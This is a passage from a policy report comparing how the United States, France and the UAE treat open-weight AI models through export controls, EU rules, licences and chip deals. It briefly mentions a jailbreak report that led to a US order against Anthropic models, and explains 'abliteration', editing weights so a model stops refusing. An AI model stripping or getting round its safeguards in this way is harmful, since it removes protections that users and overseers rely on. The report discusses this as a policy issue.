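The government has tried to restrict this kind of publication before, when it limited the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption program, and federal courts in California agreed that source code is a form of speech. The government relaxed its rules soon afterwards. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read them as an argument or a set of instructions, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects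 them.

The exception applies only after publication. Until a company uploads the weights, they are still private, and the Commerce Department could send it the kind of letter it sent Anthropic. The department would arguably have a stronger case than it did in June, because handing over weights transfers the technology itself. But it would need to know about the release in advance, and American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication.

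Like American law, China's draft exempts public technology, but it requires a licence for first publication, which has no American equivalent. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they target the right chokepoints. Obvious candidates include the moment before publication and the supply of chips.

An article in Just Security points out that requiring a licence before publication would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would defeat the purpose of releasing it openly. Export controls would also do nothing about misuse by Americans.

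The law therefore explains why Washington has not tried to control weights after publication, but not why it has done nothing beforehand. In June it was willing to use a weak legal argument against a closed model, so it could have tried a somewhat better one against an open model if it had wanted to.

### The industry letter and the case for restriction

On 24 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3's launch, 25 companies and organisations published a letter supporting open weights. The signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* include chipmakers, cloud companies, investors and businesses that build products on other people's models. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although most of their models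 are closed, and that Anthropic had not signed.

The letter argues that closing a model does not make it safe, since attackers can still break into it, people can misuse it and it can fail. If a country relies on a few closed models, one failure or government order affects everybody, as Anthropic's customers had found out in June. Defenders also need models that they can run on their own terms, as Hugging Face's engineers did that same month.

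A second argument for open models also concerns competition with China. Most governments, universities and small companies will never train a frontier model and will build on whatever they can download. Another article in Just Security argues that if Washington stopped American companies from publishing their models, those users would build on Chinese ones instead, and China's progress would not slow.

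The case for restriction also draws on the events of June, when Anthropic was able to respond to the Amazon report by switching off its model, training a new classifier and turning the model back on. It could have done none of this if it had published the weights. This argument becomes stronger as open models get better at hacking. A writer for Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

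Dean Ball of OpenAI argues on economic grounds that open weights are "inherently decelerationist", because investors will put less money into frontier models if similar ones are free. He also thinks that a world dominated by open weights would end with the state providing AI as a public service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. The effect Ball predicts is hard to see so far. In June, when good Chinese models had been free for well over a year, Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

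Both sides have money at stake. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals before OpenAI signed the letter, and a former Commerce Department official called the dispute a "cage fight" over the industry's future. Sacks accused the leading closed labs of asking the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

The safety argument for restricting an open model depends on what people can already download. Stopping the release of Amazon's Ergo would probably have made little difference to attackers, because they could download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument for review is much better when an American open model is well ahead of any model already available for free.

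### Congress in December 2026

Congress has considered both support for open models and controls on dangerous ones. In early September it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). A week later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

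By 4 December there were three more detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with support from both parties, would place government testers inside companies and let the commerce secretary stop a release. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.
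- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of them is law. Their treatment of open weights will matter a great deal, because a power to block release is much more useful if officials can use it before publication. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked legislators to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among their benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, so American policy could soon change for reasons unrelated to the gap between countries.

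### What best explains American policy

On the five-step scale, the record looks like this:

| | Own open weights | Own closed models abroad | Foreign open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2025 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last score for closed models counts only formal export rules. Anyone who accepts that the voluntary review has become a licence in practice would change the score to 4.

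The change in the first column fits the claim. The government began to support open models after American companies had lost the lead in them, and the Action Plan justified this partly by citing competition for global influence. But the change was small, from permission to modest encouragement, and it came with a new president who disliked regulation in general. Washington had also left open models alone when American companies led in them, so its tolerance did not depend on being behind.

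The claim that leading states drift toward restriction is weaker for closed models. The United States led in closed models in 2024, in May 2026 and in July 2026, but restricted them only from 12 to 30 June 2026. Because the lead lasted the whole time, it cannot explain why the restriction began or ended when it did. The order also covered models whose weights Anthropic did not intend to release, so it is weak evidence of what the government would do if a leading company wanted to publish its weights.

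Some critics think Washington is trying to keep its lead by withholding technology. An essay in Lawfare argued that American policy rests on the mistaken belief that the country can reserve its best models for itself and collect most of the profits. The June order is poor evidence of such a plan. It hurt an American company's sales, shut out close allies, and came from an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China, as Ball complained at the time.

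Alarm about security explains the June order much better. The order followed a specific report of a jailbreak, and the department withdrew it after Anthropic fixed the problem. Hostility toward the company may also have contributed. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon later labelled it a supply chain risk. Ball could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". The milder treatment of OpenAI two weeks later fits either explanation, because OpenAI cooperated and had no public quarrel with the government.

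Industry pressure and worries about China explain why the August framework exempted open models better than danger does. Published weights are harder to control than closed ones, so a government guided only by danger would have reviewed the strongest American open models first. The administration approved the framework less than two weeks after the industry letter, when officials wanted an American alternative to Kimi. Sacks and other opponents of regulation had already shaped the June executive order.

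Together, these pressures explain American policy without a general rule that leading states drift toward restriction. Such a rule may still apply if open models catch up with closed ones. Every American open model so far has been weaker than the best closed ones, so the government has never had to choose between supporting openness and keeping its lead.

### Meta's retreat from open flagships

Meta did the most to make open weights respectable in the United States, and then stopped publishing its best models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that giving models away cost Meta little revenue because it made its money from advertising, not from selling access to them. He also wanted openness to keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed technology, the way it had depended on Apple's phones.

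Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta postponed the model's largest version. That summer the company spent heavily on a new research group, and on 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The group's first flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model, though Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

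Meta published its best model when it was close to the frontier and closed its flagship after it had fallen behind, which is nearly the opposite of what the claim would predict for a company. Meta might have been preparing for a lead it hoped to win back, but cost is a simpler explanation. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI has more reason to seek revenue from its models and less reason to give competitors the results.

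The government did not push Meta to retreat from open weights. Zuckerberg's warning came one week after the government urged American companies in its Action Plan to publish open models, and Meta still signed the industry letter a year later. American policy became more favourable to open weights just as the country's best-known publisher of them was pulling back, so the government was promoting a kind of model that the largest American companies were less and less inclined to release.

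## France: open models, European rules and Mistral

France has always trailed in AI, so its case shows only how a trailing state behaves. It supports open weights, mainly to depend less on American suppliers. But the European Union makes the rules on AI models for all its members, and since August 2025 it has regulated the largest open models more strictly than Washington does, even though Europe is far behind the United States in AI.

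### What the French state has paid for

The French state helped pay for a large open model before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 about a thousand researchers, organised by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. French research bodies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million.

A year later the government set aside €40 million for "digital commons" in generative AI, meaning models and data that anyone could reuse. One recipient, a group led by the software company Linagora, used Jean Zay to train a small model called Lucie and released its weights, code and training data in January 2025. Linagora took the public demonstration offline within days because people were mocking its answers.

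President Emmanuel Macron has spoken more about companies than about AI as a shared resource. At a Paris technology fair in June 2023, he promised that France would "invest like crazy" in AI and urged its start-ups to catch up with their American and Chinese peers (Vanham, 2023). One of the entrepreneurs on stage was Arthur Mensch, whose four-week-old company, Mistral, had just raised $113 million without a product. Macron took 16 minutes to answer Mensch's question about AI (French Tech Journal, 2023).

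Macron announced €109 billion of investment at the AI summit France hosted in February 2025. Nearly all of it was private money for data centres, and a large part came from the United Arab Emirates. The summit's closing statement called for AI to be "open", inclusive and safe, among other things. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. "Open" is as vague here as in China's slogan, so the statement says little about weights. France and its partners also started a foundation, Current AI, with $400 million for public-interest AI, including open tools.

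The French state also buys from Mistral. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with the company, whose models it would run on French infrastructure. The agreement is better evidence that France wants a French supplier than that it wants published weights, because an army can use a model without its weights being public.

The government gives the same reason for most of this. At a Franco-German meeting on digital sovereignty in November 2025, Macron said that Europe did not want to be merely a customer of American and Chinese technology companies. The same concern extends well beyond AI, and in January 2026 the government decided to move civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service.

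Open models only partly solve this problem. Mistral trained its latest flagship model in its own European data centres, but on Nvidia chips, so the US government could still cut off the supply of hardware for its successor.

### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. During 2023 the negotiators added rules for foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. Spain, which chaired the talks between governments, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy turned against this in November under pressure from their own AI companies.

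Mensch argued that a model is a tool, like a programming language. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he pointed out that nobody regulates C on the grounds that people can write malware in it. Macron made much the same argument a day later. Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him asking for a law that would "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves".

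In a joint paper, the three governments then called for developers to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" that describe what a model can do and where it fails, with no penalties at first, as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reports. The paper covered both closed and open models, so it defended European developers in general. It would still have helped open models, since a publisher cannot supervise what people do with a copy.

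France lost the main argument in December, when negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models. Macron attacked the deal within days. According to Brussels Signal (2023), he said, "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans," and warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He wanted the EU to reconsider the rules if they drove its pioneers away.

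That speech is some of the most direct evidence for the claim in any of the four countries. A head of state said he opposed regulation because of his country's position in the race, whereas observers of China and the United States usually have to infer the motive. France still voted for the final text in 2024, as did every other member state.

### Where the exemption for open models ends

The AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties: to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely.

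The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft and in the Biden administration's abandoned rule. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also apply the label to models below that threshold. A developer may contest the label with evidence that its model lacks such capabilities or poses no systemic risk despite having them, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

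A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Mistral has signed the European Commission's (2025) code of practice, which has a safety and security chapter that developers can follow to show that they comply.

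Developers don't need permission to publish a model, so this is step 3 on the five-step scale. It is a strict version of step 3 because the Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after publication and, from August 2026, fine the developer.

The threshold is low enough to matter to a French company. Mistral Large 4, the company's flagship, uses 49 billion of its weights at a time. By the rule of thumb of six calculations per active weight and token, it would reach the line after about 34 trillion tokens:

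6 × 49 billion × 34 trillion ≈ 10^25

Developers often report using that much text. The hardware supports the same conclusion. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and if each managed 10^15 useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for that generation, they would pass the threshold in about a month. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold or close to it, though only Mistral knows the actual figure. Mistral's legal pages label every version they list, including Large 4's predecessor, Large 3, simply as a "General Purpose AI Model".

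Large 4 may have lost the exemption anyway because of its licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require some users to get a separate commercial agreement, and Large 4's licence requires one from companies that sell access to the model. Without the exemption, Mistral would only have to do some extra paperwork, which is a minor burden if the licence condition protects its main source of income.

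### Mistral's models by date and licence

Mistral became known for giving its models away, but it has changed its terms repeatedly. The table lists its main models. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that allow almost any use.

| Released | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
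| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | Closed |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Open weights, research use only |
| January 2025 | Mistral Small 3 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Open weights, modified MIT |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open weights, separate licence for hosting companies |

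Within eight months of its founding, Mistral stopped releasing the weights of its best models. It released Mistral Large on the day it announced a deal with Microsoft, which TIME describes as access to Microsoft's customers in exchange for computing resources. Three months earlier, France had been resisting European rules partly for Mistral's sake.

Mistral made Large 2 only partly open. Anyone could download the weights, but the company's *Model weights* lists the model under a research licence and tells companies to ask about a commercial one.

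Ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Mistral (2025) said it was "renewing our commitment" to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models. The timing suggests that free Chinese models had made restrictive terms harder to sell, although Mistral didn't give that as the reason. But it also said that customers with special needs could count on "additional commercial models". Mistral released Medium 3 as a closed model in May, followed by a closed update that it dates to August.

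Mistral's flagship became fully open only in December 2025, when the company released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and described it as its most capable model to date (Mistral, 2025).

So Mistral, a company in a trailing country, closed its models for income while its government was praising it and had not asked it to close them. The claim that trailing states favour open weights neither predicts this nor rules it out, since it concerns what governments do. The explanation from company finances predicts it well. Mistral's later return to open flagships also makes commercial sense, because few customers will buy a closed model that is weaker than free ones.

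Large 4 shows how a company can publish its best model and still protect its revenue. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone may run the model internally or build it into a product, but any business that sells access to hosted models needs Mistral's permission for commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a similar agreement only above $20 million in revenue. Mistral's has no minimum, so it also affects small European cloud companies, the kind of local supplier that French policy is supposed to encourage.

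Large 4 is well behind the leaders. According to Cornelißen, it scored 26 at its release on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's general index, while two Chinese open models scored 32 and Google's best closed model scored 59. It does better on narrower tests. Mistral reports a score of 19.7 percent on a test of code quality, just ahead of DeepSeek's 19.3 among open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.

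Mistral also earns money from its rivals' models. Its *Models Overview* offers customers Z.ai's GLM-5.3, one of the Chinese models that beat Large 4. If France barred Chinese open weights, Mistral, its national champion, would lose a product.

### After the events of 2026

The American order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June gave France a concrete example of the dependence it worried about. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral pitched Large 4 to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI. In its announcement, Mistral argued that losing a model during a cyberattack could be a security risk.

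Mistral was also more careful with this release than with its first ones. It sold access from 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. In between, security companies, selected partners and unnamed "state authorities" tested a version with fewer safeguards. This resembles the American scheme for closed models, except that Mistral seems to have arranged it voluntarily. Cornelißen notes that Mistral nevertheless admitted the model might make attacks on other people's systems easier, and promised better safeguards in the coming months.

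On 9 November Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced models. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes frontier models as a shared risk that no state or company can manage alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies as signatories. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Mistral and Hugging Face but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

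The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers agree to disclose known risks and to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits.

The declaration addresses open weights in one clause. Developers acknowledge the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They agree to address this while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The declaration includes no method for doing this, and nobody has a reliable one. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes every copy someone else has downloaded.

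None of this binds France, so its score does not change. But in 2023 Macron wanted to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, and three years later he was asking for independent, public evaluation of the models. France had not caught up by then, but models everywhere had become much better at hacking. The shift is therefore better evidence that governments respond to danger than that they respond to their rank in AI. Macron did not, however, suggest that French companies should publish less.

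### What France could do alone

France's score depends on whether European law counts as French policy.

| | Own open weights | Own closed models abroad | Foreign open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's own measures, December 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With EU law | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The first row fits the claim, because France is behind and pays for open models, although the sums are small beside what it hopes private investors will spend on data centres. The second row fits badly, because Europe moved from step 2 to step 3 for its most capable open models while it was far behind and not obviously catching up. France resisted that change, which a defender of the claim can cite, but the claim then applies only to governments that are free to follow their own interests.

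France has limited freedom to restrict open weights on its own. The AI Act applies directly in every member state and stops governments from adding their own restrictions on AI in the single market unless the Act allows them. The Commission, rather than any French agency, supervises general-purpose models. If France wanted to require a licence for publishing weights inside the EU, it would have to persuade its EU partners to change the law.

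For exports, however, EU rules let a member state control goods and technology missing from the common list for reasons of public security. France did this in early 2024, when it began requiring licences to export quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment outside the EU, without waiting for the other members. It could try the same with unpublished model weights, though it would face the same problem as Washington once a company had uploaded a model. The Act also leaves national security to member states. The French state has informal influence over Mistral as a customer and, through its investment bank, a small shareholder.

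France would count against the claim if it used any of these powers to stop Mistral from publishing a model no better than the Chinese ones people can already download. It would also count against the claim if, while still behind, it pressed the Commission to end the exemption for open models or switched its funding from open models to closed French ones.

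## The United Arab Emirates: open models built on imported chips

The United Arab Emirates trails in AI, as France does, but its main developers are public bodies. Their decisions to publish models are therefore closer to government policy than similar decisions by Mistral or Alibaba. They also depend on American chips, so Washington could influence what they publish even if the UAE never leads in any area of AI.

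### Who owns the laboratories

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. Al Bayan (2026), a Dubai newspaper, describes TII as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. MBZUAI, which develops the K2 models, is a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. The chairman of its board, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. According to MBZUAI (2026), the university is also training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents.

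G42 is a company with little independence from the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, and Mubadala is a shareholder. G42 builds data centres and has worked with MBZUAI on several models.

In January 2024 the president created a council to direct Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Tahnoon chairs it, and its members include Al Mubarak, Faisal Al Bannai (who runs TII's parent body) and the head of G42. They could presumably stop any release they disliked, but they don't necessarily choose each one. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, is a computer scientist who came from an American university, and academics tend to publish their work whether or not a government asks them to.

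### Falcon and K2

The table lists the main releases. TII's own licences are mostly permissive but forbid certain uses.

| Released | Model | Largest size, in weights | Licence | Training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | 40 billion | Royalty, then Apache 2.0 | Part of the data |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | TII's own, with limits on hosting | No |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion | TII's own | No |
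| May 2024 | K2-65B | 65 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 10 billion | TII's own | No |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 34 billion | TII's own | No |
| September 2025 | K2 Think | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Only for MBZUAI's own stage of training |
| December 2025 | K2-V2 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| January 2026 | K2 Think V2 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon | 375 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes, after a delay |

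TII first released Falcon 40B under a licence that required commercial users to pay a royalty of 10 percent on what they earned from the model above $1 million a year. It dropped the royalty within about a week, by which time Falcon 40B had reached the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models.

With Falcon 180B, TII did the opposite and tightened its terms. Companies could build the model into their own products for free, but anyone hosting it as a service for others needed TII's permission. The model again led the open leaderboard, with 68.7 points against 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2, though its training had taken about four times as much computing. A commercial motive explains both releases better than TII's lead does, although the lead could also explain this one. Two months later, TII's parent body launched AI71 to sell services built on Falcon, and free hosting by other firms would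 have competed with it.

TII has not published a language model of that size since. MBZUAI took over building large models but started well behind Meta. Its K2-65B, released in May 2024, roughly matched Llama 2, which Meta had replaced a month earlier with the much better Llama 3.

K2 Horizon is the UAE's most serious attempt so far at an open model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report, compares the largest K2 Horizon model with four open-weight models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2, and ranks it first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work. The model is weakest at expert-level science. Kimi K3, the best open model when K2 Horizon came out, is not among the four.

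Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 47 points on its general index at launch, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports. Even Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about a fourteenth as many weights as K2 Horizon, scored higher, at 52 in August (Willison, 2026).

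Later scores are lower for all models, apparently because the index changed. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists K2 Horizon at 31 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K2-V2* lists Kimi K3 at 44. If both pages use the same version of the index, the Emirati model was still 13 points behind the best open model of the summer.

### More open than the Chinese models

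MBZUAI leads in how much it publishes. By November it had released 380 intermediate versions of the six K2 Horizon models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. Other researchers can use the intermediate versions to see when a model acquires an ability, and can search the training data to check whether the test questions were in it.

On 3 September MBZUAI announced that it was releasing every model with its training data and code. The next day, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that two of the promised data sets were not publicly accessible, and that the largest model's page said its data and training code "will be released". The technical report lists both, so MBZUAI seems to have kept its promise about two months after the announcement.

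Full openness makes sense for a developer in this position. Anyone who only wants good weights can download better ones from China, so releasing weights alone would attract little notice. Very few developers publish everything, so MBZUAI could call K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history without having the best model. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) quotes Xing's aim of setting "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like".

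It also costs the country very little. By the rule of thumb of six calculations per active weight and token, the largest K2 Horizon model took

6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10^24

calculations. This is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fortieth of the one in China's draft. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 three years earlier. With stronger models already free, the release rule clearly favours publishing K2 Horizon.

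### What officials hoped to gain

Emirati institutions have given several reasons for publishing models, and some have held up better than others.

The UAE's open models have their best record in Arabic. In August 2023 G42, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras released Jais, an open model for Arabic and English, and TII followed with an Arabic Falcon in 2025. In October 2026 TII announced Falcon-Emirati, which the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) describes as a model with 7 billion weights designed for the Emirati dialect and its cultural context. Few foreign companies would build such a model for a country with perhaps a million citizens. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech recognition model a day after TII posted *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026). But a model can work in Arabic without having public weights, and K2 Horizon, the country's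 flagship, doesn't list Arabic. When Cornelißen checked, its Hugging Face pages named only English, plus Chinese for the smallest model.

It is harder to judge whether open models help the Emirates attract talent. The institute that built K2 Horizon opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. MBZUAI says this structure brings frontier development to the Emirates while drawing on the world's leading AI centres. Researchers are probably easier to recruit if they can publish their work, but if many of them stay in California, the country will get their models but less of a local industry.

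The models have brought the UAE attention, especially in 2023, when Falcon made Abu Dhabi well known among AI developers. K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 launched in September 2025, also drew criticism from researchers at ETH Zurich, who argued that its evaluation was flawed and overstated the results. K2 Horizon attracted less notice. It came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a day later Cornelißen counted between 151 and 220 downloads for each K2 Horizon model.

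The Emirates' models now depend less on foreign ones. MBZUAI made the first K2 Think, an Emirati flagship, by further training Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second version used MBZUAI's own K2-V2. K2 Horizon's weights are also MBZUAI's own, although three of the models copy the basic dimensions of Qwen3 and the two largest follow a design from DeepSeek. Xing describes the Emirates as a country that "decided to build AI rather than wait for it". The country can run these models without anyone's permission, but it cannot make the chips to train their successors.

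### American chips and their conditions

Washington has used that dependence before. G42 had close ties with Chinese companies, and in late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave both governments security assurances. Smith said the deal could eventually bring American model weights to the Emirates, and that protecting them from theft was one of the hardest problems.

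In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE agreed on a far larger project, an AI campus with five gigawatts of power. G42 builds the campus, and American companies run much of the computing. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI and its partners. In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and to keep protected technology from reaching third parties. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

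In July 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made the terms much easier by moving the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for AI chips. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justifies the change mainly by the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including the war with Iran, rather than by AI.

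The new access still has limits. Washington approves buyers of advanced chips one at a time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), which also mentions Emirati commitments to protect American technology. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only approved Emirati companies, and that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. Other private companies have to petition to join the list of approved buyers, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes. TII and MBZUAI may not need to be on the list if the department treats them as part of the government.

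The known conditions protect American chips and models. No publicly known condition limits what Emirati institutions do with weights they train themselves, though the two governments have not published everything they agreed to. MBZUAI's release of K2 Horizon less than eight weeks after the July rule took effect is better evidence, because it shows that any promise by the Emirates to keep its best models closed did not cover that model.

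### Could a supplier close Emirati models?

Before April 2027, Washington could tell G42 that renewal depends on a promise to keep certain weights private. American law exempts weights that are already public, but a condition on chips would apply earlier, before anyone trained the model. The Biden administration's abandoned rule is a partial precedent, since it would have applied to some closed weights that companies trained abroad on American chips.

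Washington would impose such a condition because of China. American export controls are meant to deny Chinese companies computing power, and an open model trained in Abu Dhabi would give them the results of that computing for free. This hardly matters at present, because Chinese companies publish better models than the UAE does. It would matter if an Emirati model overtook the best Chinese open model, even if it remained well behind the closed American ones. The UAE could then restrict its models at America's request without ever having led in AI. The claim that leading states drift toward restriction would still describe Washington's motive, but not Abu Dhabi's.

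Washington might also want the reverse, because an Emirati model that runs on Nvidia chips gives other countries an alternative to Qwen and Kimi, which the Trump administration has been looking for. The administration does not seem to have bargained very hard either. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got for relaxing its controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the export rule because it promises favourable treatment to MGX, a state-backed investment firm that had used a cryptocurrency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion deal (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). If that sort of relationship explains why the UAE gets the chips, their supply could depend more on who governs in Washington than on what MBZUAI publishes.

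A condition on Chinese models seems more likely than one on Emirati models, because American officials have worried for years about G42's ties to China.

 

Such a condition would raise the score for foreign open weights and leave the country's own releases alone.

### Whether the openness will last

Abu Dhabi may have published models mainly to get attention. On this view, Falcon showed that the country was serious about AI, the attention helped it win American partners, and now that it has those partners it will have less use for open models. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Emirates would be the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. A government with that kind of access might see little reason to pay for a weaker model of its own.

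The releases so far suggest the opposite. MBZUAI opened its new institute in the same month as the campus agreement, and its models have since become larger and more open. TII has moved toward small and specialised models, as the theory would predict, but it began in 2024, a year before the agreement. But laboratories plan large models many months ahead, so K2 Horizon may reflect decisions made before the latest easing of controls.

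The June order against Anthropic also gives the Emirates a reason to continue. It shut out Emirati users along with all the others, four weeks before Washington eased the country's access to chips. Even a favoured partner can evidently lose a closed model overnight, and a published model of its own is an inexpensive safeguard. By the same rule of thumb, training all six K2 Horizon models took about 9 × 10^24 calculations, excluding the work of generating synthetic data. If each of the 35,000 chips approved for G42 managed 10^15 useful calculations a second, together they could finish that training in about three days. Chips therefore don't limit Emirati open models to their present size. The state could train much larger ones but has so far used its computing for other things, including renting it to American companies.

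On the five-step scale, the Emirates scores 1 for its own open weights, because public institutions pay for them and promote them abroad. It scores 2 for its closed models abroad and for foreign open weights, because no Emirati rule singles out either. The Emirates fits the claim that trailing states favour openness, and is a better example than France because no higher authority makes its rules. But the country was already publishing models when it briefly led the open leaderboard in 2023, and a university's habits or a wish for attention would have produced much the same record. The Emirates has also never had to give up much to stay open, because every model it has published since Falcon 180B has been weaker than one people could already download.

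## Which events would change a government's position

None of the four governments has yet stopped a company from publishing a model's weights, despite many alarming AI incidents in 2026. Most of those incidents gave officials little reason to, often because the dangerous model was closed or because a software fix dealt with the harm better than withholding weights would have.

### Five questions to ask of an event

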